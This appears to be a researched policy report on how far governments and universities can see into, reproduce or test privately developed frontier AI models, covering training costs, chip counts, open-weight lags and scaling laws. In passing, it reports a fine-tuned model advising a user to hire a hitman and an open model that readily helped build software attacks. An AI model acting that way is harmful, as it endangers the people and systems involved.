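# Government visibility into privately developed AI, and whether outsiders can reproduce or test frontier models

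## What is the problem, and who set it out?

Frontier models are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability yet reached, and a small number of companies build them. Governments rely mostly on these companies to learn what the models can do, what went into them and how carefully they were tested. The issue is visibility, meaning what a government can find out about a model and its development, and can check for itself. The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield argues that the problem goes beyond the usual gap in expertise between a regulator and an industry. In her view, university and government laboratories can neither rebuild a frontier model nor test one properly from outside, so the public knows roughly what the companies choose to disclose.

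The word "frontier" has no settled meaning. *A Frugal AI Framework for India* (2026) describes two main kinds of definition. The first, used in the Frontier AI Safety Commitments of the 2024 Seoul summit, is based on relative capability. The second also requires that a model could pose severe risks to public safety. Relative capability is the more useful test for a question about visibility, since outsiders can lack information about a model whether or not it is dangerous.

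### From raw data to a released model

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes the several overlapping stages of making such a model. The developer, the company that trains the model, begins by collecting data, much of it from the internet. Its staff and data workers remove duplicates, filter out harmful material and put the rest into a form that a model can learn from. These choices affect the finished model. For instance, researchers have shown that filtering the data can keep a model from acquiring dangerous knowledge about biological threats.

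Pre-training comes next. The model is a neural network, a very large set of simple processing units joined by connections of varying strength. The developer runs billions or trillions of examples through it, and an algorithm adjusts the connections when the network makes mistakes. For a language model, the task is to predict the next word. The learned connection strengths are the model's weights, and whoever holds them can run, inspect and alter the model. Pre-training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Developers save copies of the weights along the way, called checkpoints, so they can return to earlier versions of the model.

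Pre-training produces a base model, which has absorbed a great deal of information but needs further work before it is a useful assistant. In post-training, the developer may fine-tune the model on chosen examples and then apply reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs and penalizes bad ones. The rewards are sometimes based on human preferences, but in mathematics and programming a computer can often check the answers automatically. Developers alternate between training and testing until they are satisfied with the results. Bengio and colleagues report that recent gains have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation during use, so a description of pre-training alone now leaves out much of what makes a model capable.

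A training run is the whole computation that sets a model's weights, including reinforcement learning. Its size is the total number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, it uses. Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) note in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* that President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required reports on models that took more than 10²⁶ FLOP to train. The Trump administration repealed the order in January 2025.

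The developer then builds the model into a product by adding filters that block harmful requests or answers, tools such as web search, and usually a system prompt. The system prompt is a standing instruction that accompanies each user's request and is generally hidden from the user. GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with other components. A person typing into a chat window cannot easily tell which of these parts shaped an answer.

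Developers release models to different degrees. Only the developer's own staff use an internal model, which may or may not be released later. Many leading companies sell black-box access through an API, an interface that lets outsiders send requests and receive outputs without giving them the weights. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, which gives them white-box access, meaning they can also inspect the weights and internal computations, though the training data and methods may stay secret. A fully open model comes with its weights, training data, code and training records.

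At every stage the developer comes to hold something that outsiders see partly or not at all.

| Stage | What the developer holds | What outsiders usually see |
|---|---|---|
| Data | The datasets, their sources, the filtering rules | A general description, often a thin one |
| Pre-training | Weights, checkpoints, architecture, amount of computation | The weights, for open-weight models only |
| Post-training | Human ratings, reward functions, fine-tuning data | A summary of methods |
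| Internal tests | Full results, including safety problems that arose in development | Whatever the developer publishes |
| Product | System prompts, filters, rules for routing requests between models | The behaviour of the finished product |
| Use | Logs of requests and answers from its users | Their own exchanges |

Developers do not hold all the relevant information. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) distinguishes upstream information, about how a model is built, from downstream information, about how it is deployed and used. Developers hold the upstream information. The organisations that deploy the model hold much of the downstream information, but often nobody collects it, in which case no disclosure rule aimed at developers would produce it.

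Access to a model is also of little use without the means to study it. Cen, Ismael and Zheng (2026) examined court cases over AI and other automated systems in *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof*, and listed seven things that the two sides hold unequally: the model, data, documentation, logs, expertise, compute (the chips and machine time for large computations) and infrastructure. They think it is a mistake that the last three get less attention than the others. A regulator with a copy of a model's weights would gain little from it without chips to run the model or staff who knew what to look for.

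### Hadfield's argument

Hadfield is a professor at Johns Hopkins University. She works on legal infrastructure, meaning the institutions and processes that produce rules, as distinct from the rules themselves. In July 2023 she proposed a national registry of frontier models with the jurist Tino Cuéllar and the technology publisher Tim O'Reilly. Hadfield writes in *AI safety and governance*, a page on her website, that registration would give governments "critically missing visibility" into the technology. She also co-wrote a 2024 paper with Kolt and others, some of them at Google DeepMind, that made "regulatory visibility" one of three goals for reporting by developers.

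Hadfield and Andrew Koh, an economist at MIT, make the argument most briefly in *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025). Hadfield makes it at greater length and with more qualifications in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (2026), a paper for the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. The summary below draws on both.

1. Training a frontier model costs too much for outsiders to repeat. Hadfield speaks of tens of millions of dollars, with further sums for fine-tuning and running the model, while Bengio and colleagues put the development of a leading model at hundreds of millions.
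2. Evaluation needs the inputs as well as the outputs. Evaluators must know the data and the training procedure, and in many cases must be able to experiment with them.
3. Smaller open-weight models are poor guides to larger ones. They "simply do not display the capabilities and behaviors of larger models", in the words of Hadfield and Koh.
4. Outsiders can buy other industrial products, take them apart and test them. Public science, such as chemistry or engineering, then helps them predict how a car or a medical device will perform.
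5. Regulators, and the academics whose research informs them, therefore need information that firms now treat as proprietary.

Much of the argument depends on the claim about evaluation, which the two texts put differently. Hadfield and Koh write without qualification that government and academic laboratories cannot evaluate these models, because evaluation requires the inputs. A few months later, Hadfield grants that black-box access allows some evaluations. In her example, an auditor tests whether a chatbot might encourage a user to self-harm by sending it suitable prompts through the API and reading the replies. This does not show how often real users write such prompts. The auditor also cannot verify which post-training steps or filters contribute to the replies, and so cannot work out what a rule should require. It is also hard to tell whether the developer changed the model after the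 test, or which of several models answered a given prompt.

The later paper is also more guarded about open models. Many developers that publish weights, including Meta with its Llama family, conceal their data and methods, and Mistral keeps its most advanced models proprietary. Hadfield adds that increased scale alone produces unexpected capabilities, even when the training methods stay the same. She acknowledges that the situation may change as increasingly powerful models like DeepSeek's become truly open.

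When conventional software fails, engineers can trace the failure to code that a person wrote, but nobody can yet do this reliably with a large neural network. Hadfield cites an experiment in which researchers fine-tuned a model on examples of insecure computer code, after which it also advised a user unhappy with a spouse to hire a hitman. If a theory could predict a model's behaviour from how it was trained, regulators would need only a description of the training. Universities could study small models if there were a theory that predicted the behaviour of large ones from them. Without such theories, people have to experiment on the model itself, so they need access to it. Disclosure can reveal only so much, because developers do not fully understand their models either. Hadfield writes only that people inside the companies "might know the answers to some of these questions".

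Secrecy does not normally stop regulators from getting information. Inspectors enter drug factories, tax authorities demand financial records, and antitrust officials subpoena commercial documents. Hadfield and Koh accept this, but argue that in those cases governments had first decided what firms must do, and the right to information followed from that decision. Governments do not yet know whether or how to regulate AI, so they lack the usual ground for demanding information, and without the information they can hardly decide what to demand. Cen and colleagues describe a similar circle in litigation, where a claimant cannot justify a request for access without evidence that only access would supply. They surveyed 24 proceedings in which the parties disputed access to the source code of TrueAllele, a program that analyses DNA evidence, and courts declined to compel disclosure in 21.

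Hadfield and Koh acknowledge a case for secrecy, since owning what they invent encourages firms to invest. They think economists have worked out this trade-off much better for patents and copyright than for trade secrets. They also warn that AI companies might manipulate the information they share, much as financial firms tend to game stress tests.

### Legibility

Hadfield describes the problem as one of legibility, a term she takes from James Scott's *Seeing Like a State* (1998). Legibility is the state's ability to identify and record what it governs. To tax land, early states needed official maps showing each plot and who owed tax on it. The Qin dynasty imposed surnames on its population from the 4th century BCE. In the United States today, every car has an identification number, and manufacturers must register medical devices and pesticides with federal agencies. Any further oversight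 depends on this registration.

Scott wrote as a critic, in a book subtitled "How Certain Schemes to Improve the Human Condition Have Failed". Hadfield uses the concept without taking up his criticism, although some of it is visible in her own example of the tax map, which replaced local knowledge and overlapping uses of land that it could not show. A register of AI models could have the same weakness, since the size of a training run is much easier to record than the model's behaviour.

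According to Hadfield, AI was fairly legible to governments until late 2022. Most systems did one narrow job, such as telling malignant tumours from benign ones, inside a product or process that belonged to an identifiable business. General-purpose models aren't tied to one use in this way. She compares them to electricity because people can build almost anything on them, and governments regulate electricity directly as well as through the appliances that run on it. She also uses "frontier" almost literally, to mean unexplored territory just beyond what is legible to the state. The size threshold that she and her co-authors suggested in 2023 was meant to mark where the state's knowledge ran out, not to estimate where danger starts.

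### Reproducing, testing and knowing

The argument involves three abilities that discussions of AI oversight often confuse. One of these is reproducing a model, which means repeating its training run and getting a model that behaves the same way. This takes the data, code, chips and skill. Reproduction is scientifically valuable because a laboratory that can train the model can also change one part of the process, such as how the data is filtered, and see what difference it makes. Even complete instructions may not yield an exact copy because, as Cen and colleagues point out, nearly identical procedures can produce different systems.

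Testing requires access to an existing model, so an outsider with an API account can test a model that no university could afford to train. How much the outsider can learn depends on the access. An audit is an outside party's examination of a model or developer against a stated question or standard. The auditor may have only black-box access, or may also have access to weights and documents. An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor who works inside the developer, with access close to an employee's.

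A government needs only a notice from the developer to know that an unreleased model exists. Leading companies have internal systems more capable than those available to the public, according to Bengio and colleagues. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) observes that a model which automates a company's own research may be more capable and more valuable than anything the company has released. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) proposes that developers report the capabilities and usage of their internal models, the safety measures around them and the governance of their use.

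Researchers can have some of these three abilities without the others. They can test an open-weight model closely but cannot reproduce it, because its training data are secret. They can do both with a fully open model if they can pay for the computation. They can run only some tests on a model behind an API, and they cannot reproduce it. They may not even know that an internal model exists.

Hadfield's premises therefore concern different problems. The cost of training affects whether outsiders can reproduce a model, though a government that can test the original may not need a copy. The need for inputs affects how far a test can go, whatever training costs. Neither premise affects whether a government knows that a model exists, since cheaper chips or better tests would not reveal one that its developer had never mentioned. The 2023 registry proposal addresses that gap most directly, but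 it would bind developers who seek to deploy a model in the country, and Hadfield leaves open how far it should cover purely internal use.

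## Why can a university not train its own copy of a frontier model?

Hadfield first points to the cost of training, which she puts at tens of millions of dollars. The evidence supports her argument for universities, and recent estimates are well above her figure. A large state, however, could pay for such a training run if it chose to. Even with enough money, neither a university nor a government could make an exact copy, because developers keep much of their data and methods secret.

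### The price of a single run

Bengio and colleagues estimate that the computation for a current frontier training run costs about $500 million. The cost of developing leading models has grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020, they report, and at that rate the largest runs will cost more than $1 billion by 2027. In 2017, Google spent less than $1,000 on its first transformer, the type of neural network behind most of today's language models. By 2023, it was spending almost $200 million on the computation for Gemini Ultra, according to *Expanding Academia's Role in Public Sector AI* (Klyman, Bao and colleagues, 2024).

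Many of these figures are outside estimates. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the resources going into AI, published a detailed estimate for Grok 4, a 2025 model from Elon Musk's company xAI. It based the size of the training run on what it knew about the preceding model, Grok 3, and on assumptions about how much larger the new run was. The result was 246 million hours on the H100, an Nvidia AI chip, which comes to $490 million at a rental price of about $2 an hour. A second method, which adds the depreciation of purchased chips to the cost of electricity, gives the same total. Both methods rely on the same estimate of the run's size, so their agreement does not confirm that estimate, and Epoch AI describes xAI's public statements as often vague. At the prices Epoch AI assumes, the run's 310 gigawatt-hours of electricity would have cost between $25 million and $62 million, a small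 part of the total.

Grok 4's training run, the largest known according to Epoch AI, took about 5 × 10²⁶ arithmetic operations (FLOP). Newer models may have used more without their developers publishing a figure. The computation used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, though spending has grown more slowly because each operation has become cheaper. The growth is uneven, and Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used less computation to train GPT-5 than it did for the earlier GPT-4.5.

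### Forty years on a thousand chips

The time a training run takes is the total number of operations divided by the number the chips together perform each second. If a university owns 1,000 H100s and each sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, together they perform 4 × 10¹⁷ operations per second. A run the size of Grok 4's would take them 1.25 billion seconds, or about 40 years.

The result depends on how close the chips come to their theoretical maximum speed. This example uses a rate of about 40% for the H100, since chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from one another. Epoch AI's count of 246 million chip-hours implies a higher rate and would reduce the time to 28 years. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) assumes 15% to 35% for pre-training on the H800, a version of the chip with slower connections. At those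 rates, the run would take 46 to 107 years. Training GPT-4.5 on 1,000 H100s would similarly take 10 to 45 years, based on Epoch AI's estimate that OpenAI used 40,000 to 100,000 of them for 90 to 165 days.

The same calculation works for real machines. Klyman and colleagues give chip counts for three American universities, Switzerland's National Supercomputing Centre and a cluster that xAI was using in 2024. They also report that academics with any access to such chips typically have between one and eight. The count for OpenAI comes from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), which converts all the company's chips into the equivalent number of H100s.

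| Machine | H100s or equivalent | Time for a run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| A well-supplied academic's share | 8 | About 5,000 years |
| Princeton's 2024 purchase | 300 | 132 years |
| Harvard's 2023 purchase | 384 | 103 years |
| University of Texas at Austin's 2024 purchase | 600 | 66 years |
| The example above | 1,000 | 40 years |
| Swiss National Supercomputing Centre | Over 10,000 | Just under 4 years |
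| xAI's cluster in 2024 | 100,000 | 145 days |
| All of OpenAI's chips, December 2025 | About 1,740,000 | 8 days |

The last row shows only the scale of OpenAI's resources. In 2025 the company used about half of its computing power to serve customers, and it would not devote all of its computing power to one training run. The Swiss figure is also optimistic, because it assumes that every other scientist in the country stops using the machine for nearly four years.

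In the table, 10,000 chips count as ten times as useful as 1,000. This is roughly true only if a fast network links them, because the chips must exchange results constantly during training. Universities therefore cannot simply pool their separate machines. Bengio and colleagues mention early experiments with training across distant sites, which may eventually widen access for scientists.

### What comes before the final run

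The figures so far cover only the final training run, which produces the model the developer releases. Before that run, the developer also pays for trial runs at various sizes, for generating artificial training data, and for models it never releases. Denain and Wu estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computation for research and development in 2024, of which only about $500 million, or 10%, went into the final runs of released models.

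The estimate draws on press reports of documents that OpenAI showed to investors in September 2024, so the last quarter of that year is a projection. The documents also spread $1 billion of research computing over "multiple years", which Epoch AI assumed meant two. Better evidence has since come from two smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, which disclosed their spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026. MiniMax spent $141 million on research computing over a year, and Denain and Wu attribute 22.6% of it to final runs. They attribute 12.3% of Z.ai's $216 million to final runs. The margins of error are wide, particularly for MiniMax's video models, but all three companies spent most of the money on things other than final runs.

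Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published a prospectus in 2026 before selling shares to the public. It spent $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of that year, up from $2.33 billion a year earlier, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) estimates that at least $5.93 billion of this went into training, research and the company's own use of Claude. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* reports that Anthropic spent nearly another $10 billion in the third quarter alone. The company runs its chips as one shared pool and does not disclose how it decides the split between training, research and customers, so even with the prospectus, outsiders can only guess what a single model cost.

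Developers spend this much on trials because a long run with the wrong method wastes the whole investment, as Anthropic researcher Sholto Douglas says in a podcast quoted in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*. Transformer's account of Grok 4 shows how little size can achieve by itself. xAI pre-trained the model on more data than any previous model, yet assessors did not find it markedly better than smaller ones such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4. Some observers suspect that it lacked its rivals' improvements in method. Even a university that raised $490 million could get a similarly disappointing result.

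However, a developer that already knows which methods work can skip many of the experiments. Denain and Wu suggest that such a competitor could match a leading company's results for a fraction of the original cost. If OpenAI's 2024 split between experiments and final training runs is typical, a complete recipe could save a follower up to nine-tenths of the computing cost. Disclosing methods would therefore make reproduction cheaper even if chip prices stayed the same. The evidence for this saving is thin so far. If followers do need fewer experiments, they should devote a larger share of their computing to final runs. MiniMax does, but Z.ai does not, and Denain and Wu call the comparison inconclusive.

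Computation is only one of the expenses. Bengio and colleagues describe post-training as moderately demanding in computation but very demanding in labour, because people must write examples and judge the model's answers. Artificial data has begun to reduce this work. For reinforcement learning, the developer also needs environments, which are collections of tasks with a way to score the results. A programming environment might contain thousands of exercises, each with tests that the finished code must pass. A count of operations understates the cost of reinforcement learning, because the model must generate answers before they can be scored, and Denain and Wu note that chips run less efficiently during generation.

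Universities also struggle to keep people who know how to train frontier models. Klyman and colleagues report that new PhDs in AI were equally likely to enter academia or industry in 2011, but by 2020 nearly 70% chose industry. The average American computer science professor earned $113,000 a year, while an AI research scientist at a company such as Meta earned $335,000. Companies also attract researchers because they have the chips that ambitious experiments need. People who have never worked on a large training run have had little chance to learn how to manage one, so the shortage is hard for a university to fix by buying hardware.

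### Why money would not buy an exact copy

A government laboratory with the necessary chips and staff and several billion dollars could train a large and capable model, but it could not reproduce a particular company's model without information from that company.

To train its own copy of a frontier model, a university would need the same training documents, filtered the same way and used in the same proportions and order, because different data produce different weights. It would also need the network's design, the settings that control how far each example shifts the weights, and the human ratings, tasks and scoring rules used in post-training. Nobody can work all of this out from the finished model's answers, because many combinations of data and methods could produce similar answers on any given test.

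Companies usually publish little about their training data. Bengio and colleagues accept that there are legitimate reasons for this, such as protecting intellectual property and keeping the model secure, but warn that secrecy can also hide the use of copyrighted or unlicensed material. Even if a public laboratory learned exactly what data a company had used, it might therefore have no right to use the same material.

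Even with the complete recipe, a university's copy would differ slightly from the original. Training usually starts from random weights, and rounding errors vary with the order in which the chips add up their results. These differences accumulate over a long run. A close match would be enough for most scientific purposes, but a regulator investigating a specific failure might need the exact model that failed.

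Distillation, in which one model learns from the outputs of another, is a cheaper way to imitate a model. Bengio and colleagues report that researchers have produced highly capable models this way with as few as 1,000 examples from a leading one. On a larger scale, Anthropic disclosed that MiniMax had extracted more than 13 million exchanges from Claude, according to Denain and Wu. The result is a separate model that resembles the original in the areas the examples cover but may behave quite differently elsewhere, so testing it would not settle a question about the original.

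For examining an existing model, the simplest copy is a duplicate of its weights. The developer can make one at almost no cost, and a government would then need only enough chips to run it. Retraining is for experiments on the training process. A proper comparison needs at least two training runs, one with the change being tested and one without it, so an experiment at Grok 4's size would cost about $1 billion.

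### Universities, public machines and what a state could afford

Researchers worried about the gap between companies and universities well before the current generation of models. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (Marciniak, 2026) cites Ahmed and Wahed, who wrote in 2020 of a "de-democratisation" of AI research. It also cites a 2024 study by Besiroglu and colleagues on how unequal access to computing threatens independent scrutiny.

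Klyman and colleagues provide the fullest set of measurements, which covers the period up to the end of 2024. Until 2014, universities produced more notable machine-learning models each year than companies. In 2023, companies produced 51, universities 15 and governments two. Companies had over 1,000 times as much computing power as universities, and many of their models were more than 50 times larger than university models. Meta announced it would buy 350,000 H100 GPUs in the same week that Princeton announced its purchase of 300.

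Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew about 17-fold between the end of 2023 and the end of 2025. Harvard would have had to expand from 384 chips to about 6,500 to keep pace. Four other developers each had the equivalent of more than 600,000 H100s by December 2025. Google DeepMind, one of the four, had about 1.6 million, close to OpenAI's total. The estimates are uncertain, and DeepMind's true figure could be from about 1 million to 2.5 million, but no plausible error is large enough to close the gap between these companies and a university.

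Public programmes narrow the gap only slightly. In the United States, the National AI Research Resource began as a pilot to give researchers shared access to computing and data. Klyman and colleagues called it "an excellent start" that needed much more money, and they supported the CREATE AI Act, a bill to expand it. They recommended the Swiss centre as a model. Its 10,000 chips are a lot for a small country, but OpenAI had about 170 times as many by the end of 2025.

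The shortfall reflects what governments have decided to spend. In 2021 American federal agencies allocated $1.5 billion to academic AI research, while the global industry invested over $340 billion. One training run on the scale of Grok 4 would have used about a third of the federal money. But the National Security Commission on AI, an official advisory body, recommended $32 billion a year for civilian AI, enough for about 65 such runs. Hadfield's first premise is therefore much stronger for universities than for governments. A rich state could train a very large model, but it would have to recruit the staff and develop its own methods, and it would still not have a copy of anyone else's model.

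A government that bought one large computer would also have to keep spending, or it would soon be as unable to train a frontier model as universities are now. Bengio and colleagues cite forecasts that the computation used in the largest training runs could grow 125-fold by 2030. A run of that size would take the Swiss machine about 500 years.

However, Bengio and colleagues report that better methods cut the computation needed for a given level of performance by a factor of two to six each year. Over three years this compounds to a factor of between 8 and 216, which would shorten the 40-year run on 1,000 chips to between five years and ten weeks. A university could hope to match today's frontier a few years late if the better methods became public. This would be valuable to science but much less helpful to a regulator, because the regulator has to deal with a model while people are using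 it.

### Research that needs no frontier-scale run

Chesterman and Loy (2026), in *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, argue that universities cannot keep up with corporate laboratories and, instead of competing, should judge the quality of research, keep track of where knowledge comes from and act as a counterweight to private interests. Klyman and colleagues disagree. They want universities to take a leading part in building frontier models, partly because students who can learn how to build them only inside a company will go and work for one. They propose large, government-backed research institutions and cite particle physics laboratories as a precedent.

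Researchers can do a great deal of useful work on small machines. Marciniak lists research on efficient methods, smaller models and how people use AI. Studies of how a finished model behaves toward its users could also go on the list, since they need access to the model but no training run. Marciniak asks whether universities keep enough computing power to test companies' claims and identify risks without depending on the companies they are examining. He does not claim that universities are entitled to unlimited computing power.

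That condition is a problem for Chesterman and Loy's proposal. They themselves note that universities find it increasingly hard to interrogate or reproduce proprietary models. A university that stops building models to concentrate on judging them will save money on chips, but it will need the developers' cooperation, or a legal right to information, even more than before.

The way companies develop models nevertheless gives some support to research on a smaller scale. Denain and Wu describe how developers run experiments at various sizes and use the results to choose a method before they commit to a final run. Developers evidently believe that small models can reveal something about large ones, since they stake hundreds of millions of dollars on it. But they can check each prediction against the finished large model, which a university working only with small models cannot do.

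## Can smaller or openly released models stand in for the closed ones?

Researchers without access to a closed model's internals can download and study an open model instead. Hadfield and Koh doubt that this helps, because smaller open-weight models do not behave like larger ones. But some open models are large. Kimi K2, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in 2025, has about a trillion weights. The best open models now match what closed ones could do some months earlier, which is enough for much scientific research. Small models are good guides to only some properties of large ones. Regulators cannot learn how a particular closed product behaves by studying either small or open models.

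### What a download contains

Researchers with a model's weights can record its internal activity while it answers a question, then alter that activity and see how the answer changes. They can fine-tune the model on their own examples. They can also repeat an experiment on the same model years later, whereas a company can update or withdraw a model behind an API at any time. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) does some of its safety research on open-weight models for such reasons, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*.

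Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Z.ai's open-weight model GLM-5.2. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) describes how staff downloaded the weights, ran them on CAISI's own cloud servers and reproduced two of Z.ai's published scores to rule out errors in their set-up. Scores on mathematics tests fell by 5% to 10% without a prompt that Z.ai recommends. CAISI had to test OpenAI's and Anthropic's models through an API. Its capability tests used versions that the public cannot get, with some safeguards switched off.

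Even a simple test is less reliable when the training data is secret, because if a model was trained on the questions, its score will overstate its ability. Z.ai claimed that GLM-5.2 was roughly between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 at coding. On PortBench, a private CAISI test in which models rewrite software tools in another programming language, GLM-5.2 scored 42%, against 61% for Opus 4.8 and 78% for GPT-5.5. GLM-5.2 trailed GPT-5.5 by only 6 percentage points on SWE-bench Verified, a public set of programming problems. The gap may be smaller on the public test because its questions leaked into GLM-5.2's training data, or because the two tests require different skills, and outsiders can't tell which without seeing that data.

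A downloaded model also comes without the filters and monitoring that surround a commercial product. GLM-5.2 never refused to help in ten tasks that involved building a working attack on software, but this does not show whether a closed product's filters would stop the same requests.

### Models with nothing held back

A few projects also publish their data and training records. The best known are Olmo, from the Allen Institute for AI, a Seattle non-profit; Marin, led from Stanford University; and Apertus, from two Swiss universities and the national supercomputing centre. Researchers can search Olmo's training text for passages that match an answer. They can also go back to a checkpoint, change the data that follows and rerun only the last part of the training, so they can test how training data affects the model with much less computing. Marin also publishes its failed trials.

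These were the largest versions at the end of 2025. A token is a word or part of a word, and training takes about six operations per weight for each token.

| Model | Weights | Training tokens | Approximate FLOP | Fraction of Grok 4's run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 | 32 billion | 6 trillion | 1.2 × 10²⁴ | 1/400 |
| Marin 32B | 32 billion | 6.4 trillion | 1.2 × 10²⁴ | 1/400 |
| Apertus | 70 billion | 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | 1/80 |

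The Allen Institute reported that the reasoning version of Olmo 3 performed nearly as well as Qwen 3, an open-weight model of the same size from Alibaba. The Apertus team reported that its model performed about as well as Llama 3.1, which Meta released in 2024. All four models perform well below frontier models.

Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 took 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, slightly less than Apertus, yet Kimi K2.5 is far more capable, so computation is not the main reason for the gap. Better data and much heavier post-training probably explain it, but Moonshot has not published the data. Researchers therefore have to choose between the models they can study most completely and the models most like those in commercial use.

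### How many months behind?

The usual measure of the gap between closed and open-weight models is how long an open-weight model takes to match a closed model's score. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* collects the organization's estimates of this lag for particular skills and for its Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one number. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gives the newest estimate for hacking skills. The most recent general comparison is Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), which counts the days open models took to reach earlier frontier scores.

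| Source | Date | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | General capability | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | General capability | 4 months |
| CAISI | July 2026 | General capability of GLM-5.2 | About 6 months |
| AISI | July 2026 | Cyber tasks | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | September 2026 | Reasoning about photos of furniture assembly | About 7 months |
| Barry | October 2026 | Cyber tasks | 6 to 7 months |
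| Raschka | December 2026 | Earlier frontier scores | 93 days (Kimi K3.1 Pro), 177 days (Amazon Ergo) |

These figures do not form a trend, because they measure different things. AISI's range comes from two kinds of test. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 did as well as closed models released four months earlier. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got only as far as a model almost seven months older. AISI gives the second result less weight because it has fewer tests of that kind, and warns against drawing conclusions about other skills.

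The estimates for single models are also rough. Epoch AI gives Kimi K2.6, from April 2026, a score of 151.6, with an uncertainty range of 148.4 to 159.3. That range includes both GPT-5 (150.0), which was eight months old at the time, and GPT-5.5 (158.2), which came out three days later. An average over several models is more reliable, but a difference of a month or two between studies still means little.

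Claims that an open model has caught up with closed ones usually rest on one test. PYMNTS's *Open Models Crowd the Top as Kimi and Mistral Match the Frontier* reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro beat OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on a financial research benchmark, though Kimi's developer, Moonshot, promotes finance as a use. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3, an earlier model in the series, performed "significantly below" the newest closed models in cyber tests.

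### Is a lag of months short enough?

Smaller or openly released models can stand in for closed ones in most scientific work. A finding about how language models store facts or learn to deceive is still valuable after a better model comes out. Researchers can also get the hardware they need. Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics card match the frontier within a year. Open models can also support research with immediate practical consequences. In October 2026, Epoch AI showed that GLM-5.3 could develop working attacks from Firefox security fixes that were public but had not yet reached users, at about $1,000 per attack.

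A four-month lag can leave a regulator who relies on open models two releases behind. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 in December 2025, GPT-5.4 in March and GPT-5.5 in April. With that lag, an open model equal to GPT-5.2 would have appeared at about the same time as GPT-5.5. These lags are also measured from the closed model's release, so they leave out any time the developer spent using it internally before that.

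AISI treats the lag between closed and open models as time to prepare. Once a closed model can carry out a dangerous attack, defenders have a few months before anyone can download a model that does the same without safeguards. To use that time, a government has to know at the start what the closed model can do, and it can't learn that by testing open models.

Models with similar abilities can also behave differently. CAISI found GLM-5.2 similar to Claude Opus 4.6 in cyber skills, but GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biological questions more often than the American models in the comparison. How a model responds to a dangerous request or a distressed user depends heavily on its post-training, which differs between companies. Testers would therefore have to run the self-harm test that Hadfield describes on the chatbot in question.

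The supply of open models also depends on companies that can stop releasing them. Meta published the weights of its Llama models, but Epoch AI lists the company's April 2026 model, Muse Spark, as available only through an API.

### What a small model predicts about a large one

For the claim about smaller models, Hadfield and Koh cite *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, a 2020 paper by Jared Kaplan and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI. It is an odd source for the claim because its main result is that models improve predictably with size.

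Kaplan and colleagues measured loss, which is high when a model gives a low probability to the token that actually comes next. They trained many models, the largest with about 1.5 billion weights, and found that loss falls smoothly as computation grows:

L ∝ C^(−0.05)

Here L is the loss and C is the computation, assuming the developer divides it well between model size and data. Ten times the computation multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.05), or 0.89, a cut of about 11%. A thousand times the computation cuts it by 29%. A model with a loss of 2.0 typically gives the right token a probability of 13.5%. With ten times the computation, the loss falls to 1.78 and the probability rises to 16.8%. In 2022, researchers at DeepMind revised the balance between model size and data and added a floor below which loss cannot fall, but kept the smooth curve.

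Small models therefore predict the average loss of large ones well. But loss is averaged over all kinds of text, so an 11% cut could come from slightly better grammar everywhere or from a new ability to do arithmetic. Kaplan and colleagues warned that smooth progress in loss may hide changes in what a model can do. Their paper does not cover post-training, and it leaves open whether small models show what large ones will do. It gives Hadfield and Koh a reason for caution, but no evidence that small models fail to show this.

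The law also holds only while the method stays the same. Epoch AI's index puts Kimi K2.5 at 148.2 and Grok 4 at 147.4, although Epoch estimates that Grok 4 took 86 times as much computation. The estimate for Grok 4 is speculative, but even with a large error, two models of similar ability would still differ widely in computation. A newer small model can be a better guide to a large one than an older model of the same size.

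### Do abilities appear suddenly?

In 2022, Jason Wei and colleagues, many of them at Google, collected dozens of tasks at which small models did no better than chance and large ones did well. They called these abilities emergent, meaning that nobody could have predicted them by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. If this is common, a university that studies only small models will miss the abilities that matter most.

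Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues at Stanford replied in 2023 that many of the jumps come from the way researchers score the tests. If a ten-token answer counts as correct only when every token is right, a model that gets each token right 80% of the time will answer correctly 11% of the time (0.8¹⁰). At 90% per token the figure is 35%, and at 95% it is 60%. Steady improvement in the underlying skill therefore makes the score rise sharply. In one large collection of tests, over 92% of the apparent jumps occurred under two all-or-nothing scoring rules like this one.

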